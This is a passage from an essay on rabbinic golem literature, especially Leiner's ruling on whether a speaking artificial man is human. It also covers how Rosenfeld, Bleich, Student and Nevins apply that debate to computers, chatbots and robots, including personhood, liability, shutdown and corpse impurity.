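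| Speech as a sign of the higher soul (Maharsha) | has only an animal's spirit | human, if anyone could make him (inferred) | only the speaking man's corpse defiles as human (inferred) |
| Understanding (Emden) | an animal in human form | human if he also understands (inferred) | only an intelligent man's corpse defiles as human (inferred) |
| Soul and commandments (Tzadok) | human, with a non-Jew's standing | human, perhaps a Jew (inferred) | Rava's man: by touch and carrying, roof disputed; a speaking Jew: also under a roof (inferred) |
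| Supernatural origin (*Tzafnat Paneach*) | neither man nor animal | the same (inferred) | neither a corpse's nor a carcass's (inferred) |
| Power of speech (Leiner) | an animal in human form | human if complete | complete man: as any human; Rava's man: not as a human (inferred) |

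## How modern writers apply the passage to computers and AI

For Leiner and the rabbis who disagreed with him, an artificial man who could speak was only hypothetical, but computers made the case seem less remote. In 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, attended the dedication of a computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute and named it "Golem I" (Nevins 2019, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*). Rosenfeld (1966) asked in *Religion and the Robot* whether an intelligent computer might be human under halakha.

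Writers on AI usually begin with Ashkenazi's question about the minyan, which according to Jewish Journal comes up in "countless discussions" of AI and Judaism. They cite Leiner less often, although he is arguably more useful to them because he says what would follow if an artificial man did speak.

### Rosenfeld's intelligent computer

Rosenfeld returned to the subject in the spring 1977 issue of *Tradition*, an American journal of Orthodox thought. Rabbi David S. Shapiro had pointed him to Leiner's passage, and Rosenfeld based an argument about machines on it.

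1. Leiner and the Bahir imply that an intelligent golem is possible in theory.
2. Only a sinless person could make one by supernatural means, but this limit "presumably" does not apply to advanced technology.
3. A golem from a laboratory could be biological or mechanical. The golems in the older literature, after all, came from dust.
4. Its shape should not matter either. A child of human parents is human whatever it looks like, and human manufacture might take the place of human parentage.
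5. It is therefore "conceivable" that an intelligent computer could be human in halakha.

The second step is partly right. Leiner thinks that sin weakens a mystic's creative power, and the same doesn't seem true of engineers, since a dishonest programmer can write a program that talks. But if the maker need not be righteous, Leiner's premise that the works of the righteous are their offspring no longer helps. Rosenfeld cites Ashkenazi for the idea that manufacture might replace parentage, but Ashkenazi was also writing about the works of the righteous.

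Mystical making is also harder to separate from natural making than Rosenfeld assumes. The thirteenth-century Provençal scholar Menachem Meiri wrote that producing creatures without sexual reproduction is not sorcery if the method is natural. Grossman takes him to mean that Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya made their calf with what people now call technology. Asher Weiss finds this baffling, because he believes that science cannot create life. Meiri was commenting only on the calf, but if he was right about it and Rava worked in the same way, the Talmud's mute man was a product of technology, and Leiner's rule about sin would apply to engineers after all.

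The deeper problem with the fourth step is that Rosenfeld needs manufacture to make up for a strange shape but not for a missing mind, and he does not explain the difference. A misshapen child is human because of its birth, and so is a child with no intelligence. If manufacture fully substituted for birth, Rava's mute man would also be human, which Leiner denies.

In discussing brain transplants, Rosenfeld also cites a passage in the Jerusalem Talmud (Niddah 3:2) about a hypothetical creature with a human body and an animal's face. The creature is reading from the Torah when somebody tells it to come and be slaughtered. Rosenfeld infers that judging a creature by its face would be absurd, which might support a test of intelligence. J. David Bleich, who surveyed halakhic writing, holds that a creature's species depends on its mother. In *Cloning* (1998), he follows a traditional commentary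 that takes the passage to mean that such a creature could not survive, so the question would never come up. On this reading, the passage does not support a test of intelligence.

Leiner's own wording is also stricter than Rosenfeld's conclusion, because he described a man who was complete and indistinguishable from the one God made. Rava's man showed by his silence that he fell short of this standard, but the ability to talk would not necessarily be enough to meet it, since a talking computer in a cabinet would still be easy to distinguish from a human being.

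Rosenfeld goes further, suggesting that if an artificial man can be human without a human shape, intelligent dolphins or Martians might be human too. He does not define intelligence, but he connects it with verbal communication and presumes that chimpanzees who sign simple sentences do not have enough of it. He asks, "Where do we draw the line?" but does not answer.

### How far the authorities agree

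Rosenfeld writes that "virtually all the authorities" would accept an intelligent golem as human in every respect, but of those he discusses, only Leiner says so outright. Rosenfeld infers that Emden would agree, and says only that the Maharsha "might agree". He mentions Joseph Rosen's *Tzafnat Paneach* as an exception, and reasons that a view based on supernatural origin would not apply to a golem made in a laboratory. That seems correct, but answering this objection does not show that any more of the authorities agree with Leiner.

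Bleich is more cautious. He notes that the authorities who deny that a golem is human never mention a golem with reason, and he considers it "possible, but not demonstrable" that they would make an exception for one.

Tzadok of Lublin is a clearer difficulty, because he considered a golem with reason and still excluded it from the minyan. So even a rabbi who accepts the golem's intelligence and humanity may not treat it as human "in all respects". Others thought the case could never arise. Bleich cites the Maharal of Prague, who held that nobody can create a man who speaks, because a man cannot create his equal any more than God can create His.

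### Bleich's classes and the chatbot

Bleich's article is about human cloning. He discusses the golem because it was the only kind of human created without sex that rabbis had written about, and he sorts their opinions into four views.

| View of the golem | Authorities |
|---|---|
| It has the status of an animal | Emden, *Chesed le-Avraham* and possibly Ashkenazi |
| It is human in every sense | Tzadok |
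| It is human only if it can speak | the Maharsha and Leiner |
| It does not have the status of a living creature | Rosen |

Bleich then uses Leiner's view to argue that a clone would be human because it would speak, even if the law treats it as a golem. For the stricter authorities, he argues instead that a clone grows from human tissue. He repeats a remark attributed to the Talmudist Chaim Soloveitchik that a horse is a horse because its mother was one. Only the argument from speech could support counting a computer as human, since a computer has no mother and does not grow from human tissue.

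In a later book, *Jewish Law and Contemporary Issues*, Bleich divides the opinions differently. Gil Student, a rabbi who edits TorahMusings.com, reports in Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster* that under the new division a golem may be a Jew, a non-Jew, an animal or an inanimate object. This division is useful for deciding how to treat a particular golem, but Leiner's view spans two of the classes. He would call a complete artificial man a Jew, since he counts such a man toward the minyan, but he calls Rava's man an animal.

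Student applies the four classes to chatbots such as ChatGPT. He rules out the first two because there is no precedent for a human being who has no body and exists only through digital communication. He rules out the third because a chatbot does not move and has no biological vitality. He accepts the remaining class, object, "for lack of a better halachic model". On this view, shutting down a chatbot is no more murder than smashing a rock, though wasting it without reason could break the rule against needless destruction.

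He also says that chatbots lack autonomy. That description fits programs that only answered questions better than it fits current systems. Nevins's 2025 essay on Numbers 19 describes "agentic" AI that uses tools to make appointments and buy plane tickets, and that people are beginning to use for decisions in health care, policing and warfare. Yet this kind of agency would not make a program human under the older tests, because Rava's man also went on an errand and Emden compared him to a dog.

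Student's point about the body is stronger, since an AI agent that can book a flight still has no body. A robot does have one, and he accepts that a future AI might too. Bleich reasons that if a creature without human parents is not human, then one without animal parents should not count as an animal, and this applies even to robots. Leiner classed a golem that was not a man as an animal in human form, but by Bleich's reasoning a machine that failed Leiner's test might not count even as an animal.

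The choice of class also affects who pays for damage. In halakha an owner pays for harm done by his ox but not for harm done by his slave, because a slave has a mind of his own and might burn a neighbour's grain to spite his owner. Grossman thinks the same reasoning could excuse the owner of a truly intelligent AI, although he sees a strong public interest in holding someone responsible. Student treats the chatbot as an object and would make its owner pay for typical and foreseeable damage.

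### Beings outside the law's categories

Student has doubts about comparing AI to a golem. In Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), he complains that Jewish discussion of AI begins with the golem and often goes no further. He lists Leiner's question about the corpse among several others, including whether a golem that finds lost property may keep it or must give it to its maker. He enjoys such puzzles but thinks the arguments fall below "the standards of normal halachic argumentation", and he points out that Ashkenazi relies on stories that nobody has to take literally.

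The criticism applies more to Ashkenazi's comparison with an adopted orphan than to Leiner's argument, which also draws on the ordinary law of murder and the legal standing of deaf-mutes. But without the story of Rava's man, Leiner would have little evidence about what a made man is.

Student still takes seriously the larger question of how people should treat a whole class of beings that belong to no legal category. He asks whether people could lie to, rob or kill such beings without consequence. Horowitz's defence of Joseph's brothers, if it applied generally, would imply that assaulting a lifelike female robot is perfectly moral, which Student finds hard to believe. He suggests that a reasoning machine might have to obey the laws that people can discover without revelation, such as those against murder and theft, and that people would have to refrain from harming it in turn, because society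 would otherwise become chaotic.

This protection does not require the machine to be an *adam*, the word on which corpse impurity depends. If Student is right, it could be wrong to destroy an AI even if its remains would not make a priest impure. Leiner's proof does not allow for such a being, because he infers directly from Rabbi Zeira's right to kill the man that the man was an animal.

Nevins reaches a firmer verdict about machines. The Conservative movement's law committee approved his 2019 responsum by eighteen votes to none. For the golem he relies on Ashkenazi and Emden, and he does not mention Leiner in that discussion, in the rulings or in the bibliography. He summarises the tradition by saying that "our halakhists denied that a golem could join a minyan", which is true of the golems they knew about but leaves out Leiner's complete man. He rules that artificial agents may help people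 perform commandments, for example by fetching a prayer book, but do not become human or Jewish. He grants that machines may generate speech, but thinks they lack the capacity to feel responsible, fear failure or love.

Nevins's 2025 essay is about Numbers 19:14, the verse behind Leiner's question, but it does not cite Leiner either. Nevins proposes that mortality may be the essence of being a person, and ends by suggesting that only a person who can become impure can be pure. He discusses contracting impurity, whereas Leiner asked who transmits it after death. Contracting impurity would not distinguish people from machines very well, since the same verse makes the objects in the tent impure, and a computer there might become impure as a metal bowl does.

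### Whether a program has the power of speech

Leiner ruled only on men made by mystical means, so applying his ruling to software is an extrapolation. A program that answers when someone speaks to it would seem to pass the test that Rava's man failed. Whether that is enough depends on what Leiner meant by the power of speech.

Leiner named only speech, but his modern readers use broader terms. Rosenfeld writes of intelligence, while Grossman says that Leiner allows for a "fully sentient" artificial being, whom halakha would treat as human "for all matters". Speech, intelligence and sentience go together in an ordinary adult, so the choice of term usually makes little difference, but a machine could reason well and feel nothing. Leiner's proof text was the "speaking spirit" that God breathed into Adam. If he meant the spirit and not just the ability to speak, a program's sentences might be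 no evidence that it has one.

He treats deaf-mutes as having the power of speech without the use of it, which supports this reading. Software might be the opposite case. Grossman refers to an article that discusses Alan Turing's test for machines and John Searle's reply to it. Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an examiner can tell its conversation from a person's. Searle described a "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written rules. Someone who agrees with Searle could say that the room uses speech without having the power of speech.

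Nevins makes a similar reply to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who thinks engineers could build a computer that describes its own awareness much as people do. Nevins holds that imitating such reports would not make the machine a person.

Rabbi Zeira's conversation also differs from Turing's test. Bleich argues that Rabbi Zeira must already have known that the man was artificial, since otherwise he could not have ruled out an ordinary mute. He was therefore testing how well Rava had made the man, not whether the man was artificial. People who talk to a chatbot are usually in the same position, because they know it is a machine, and a fluent answer does not show what it has besides fluency.

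Fluent software is also a counterexample to the connection Leiner made between speech and a sinless maker. A medieval legend had already provided one. Bleich quotes a version from disciples of the German mystic Judah the Pious, in which Ben Sira and his father Jeremiah study the *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years and produce a man who talks. The man warns them that people may come to worship him and tells them how to turn him back into ashes, and they do. Neither maker is among the four people who, according to the Talmud, died without sin. Leiner could reject the legend or say that Jeremiah was righteous enough. But if the man was complete, then by Leiner's reasoning his makers killed a human being, even though he had asked them to.

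Grossman also reports that in 2017 the Israeli ethicist Yuval Cherlow said AI indistinguishable from human intelligence "will never be created", and called this the accepted position of faith. If he is right, there is no need to ask whether such an AI would count as human. Cherlow added that intelligence is only one part of being human. This point would hold even if machines matched human intelligence, and it fits Leiner's requirement of a complete man.

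### What would count as its corpse

Another article in Jewish Vues sets aside the debate over whether AI thinks and says that it "is not alive". If so, it cannot die, and Leiner's question about a corpse does not arise. If a program did meet his standard and then came to an end, there would still need to be a body in a particular place, because a corpse conveys impurity through touch, carrying or a shared roof. But a program may be stored on many machines, each of which may also run other programs. Deleting the files would leave nothing for a kohen to avoid, much as Rava's man left only dust.

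Rosenfeld considered the death of a computer, though he did not connect it with Leiner's question. He held that identical computers running the same program would be distinct individuals, and that switching one off could count as killing it even if a perfect recording survived. He regarded the recording as a "blueprint" and anyone rebuilt from it as somebody new. He recognized that breathing and heartbeat could not be the criteria for a machine's death, but he did not propose others.

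Rosenfeld's comparison fits a program that someone erases and later reloads from a copy. A machine that keeps its memory while the power is off seems closer to another of his examples, a deep-frozen person whom doctors could revive. He thought the law might not regard that person as dead. By the same reasoning, a computer would leave no corpse as long as someone could restart it.

Among AI systems, a robot comes closest to fitting Leiner's question because it has a body. If a robot held the only copy of a program, and the program ended for good, the machine left behind would be the obvious candidate for a corpse. The verses in Numbers do not mention flesh, so being made of metal does not clearly disqualify it. But a kohen who saw steel and wiring would have good reason to doubt that this was Leiner's complete man. If the robot was only an object, he could stay in the room and even carry it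 out himself.
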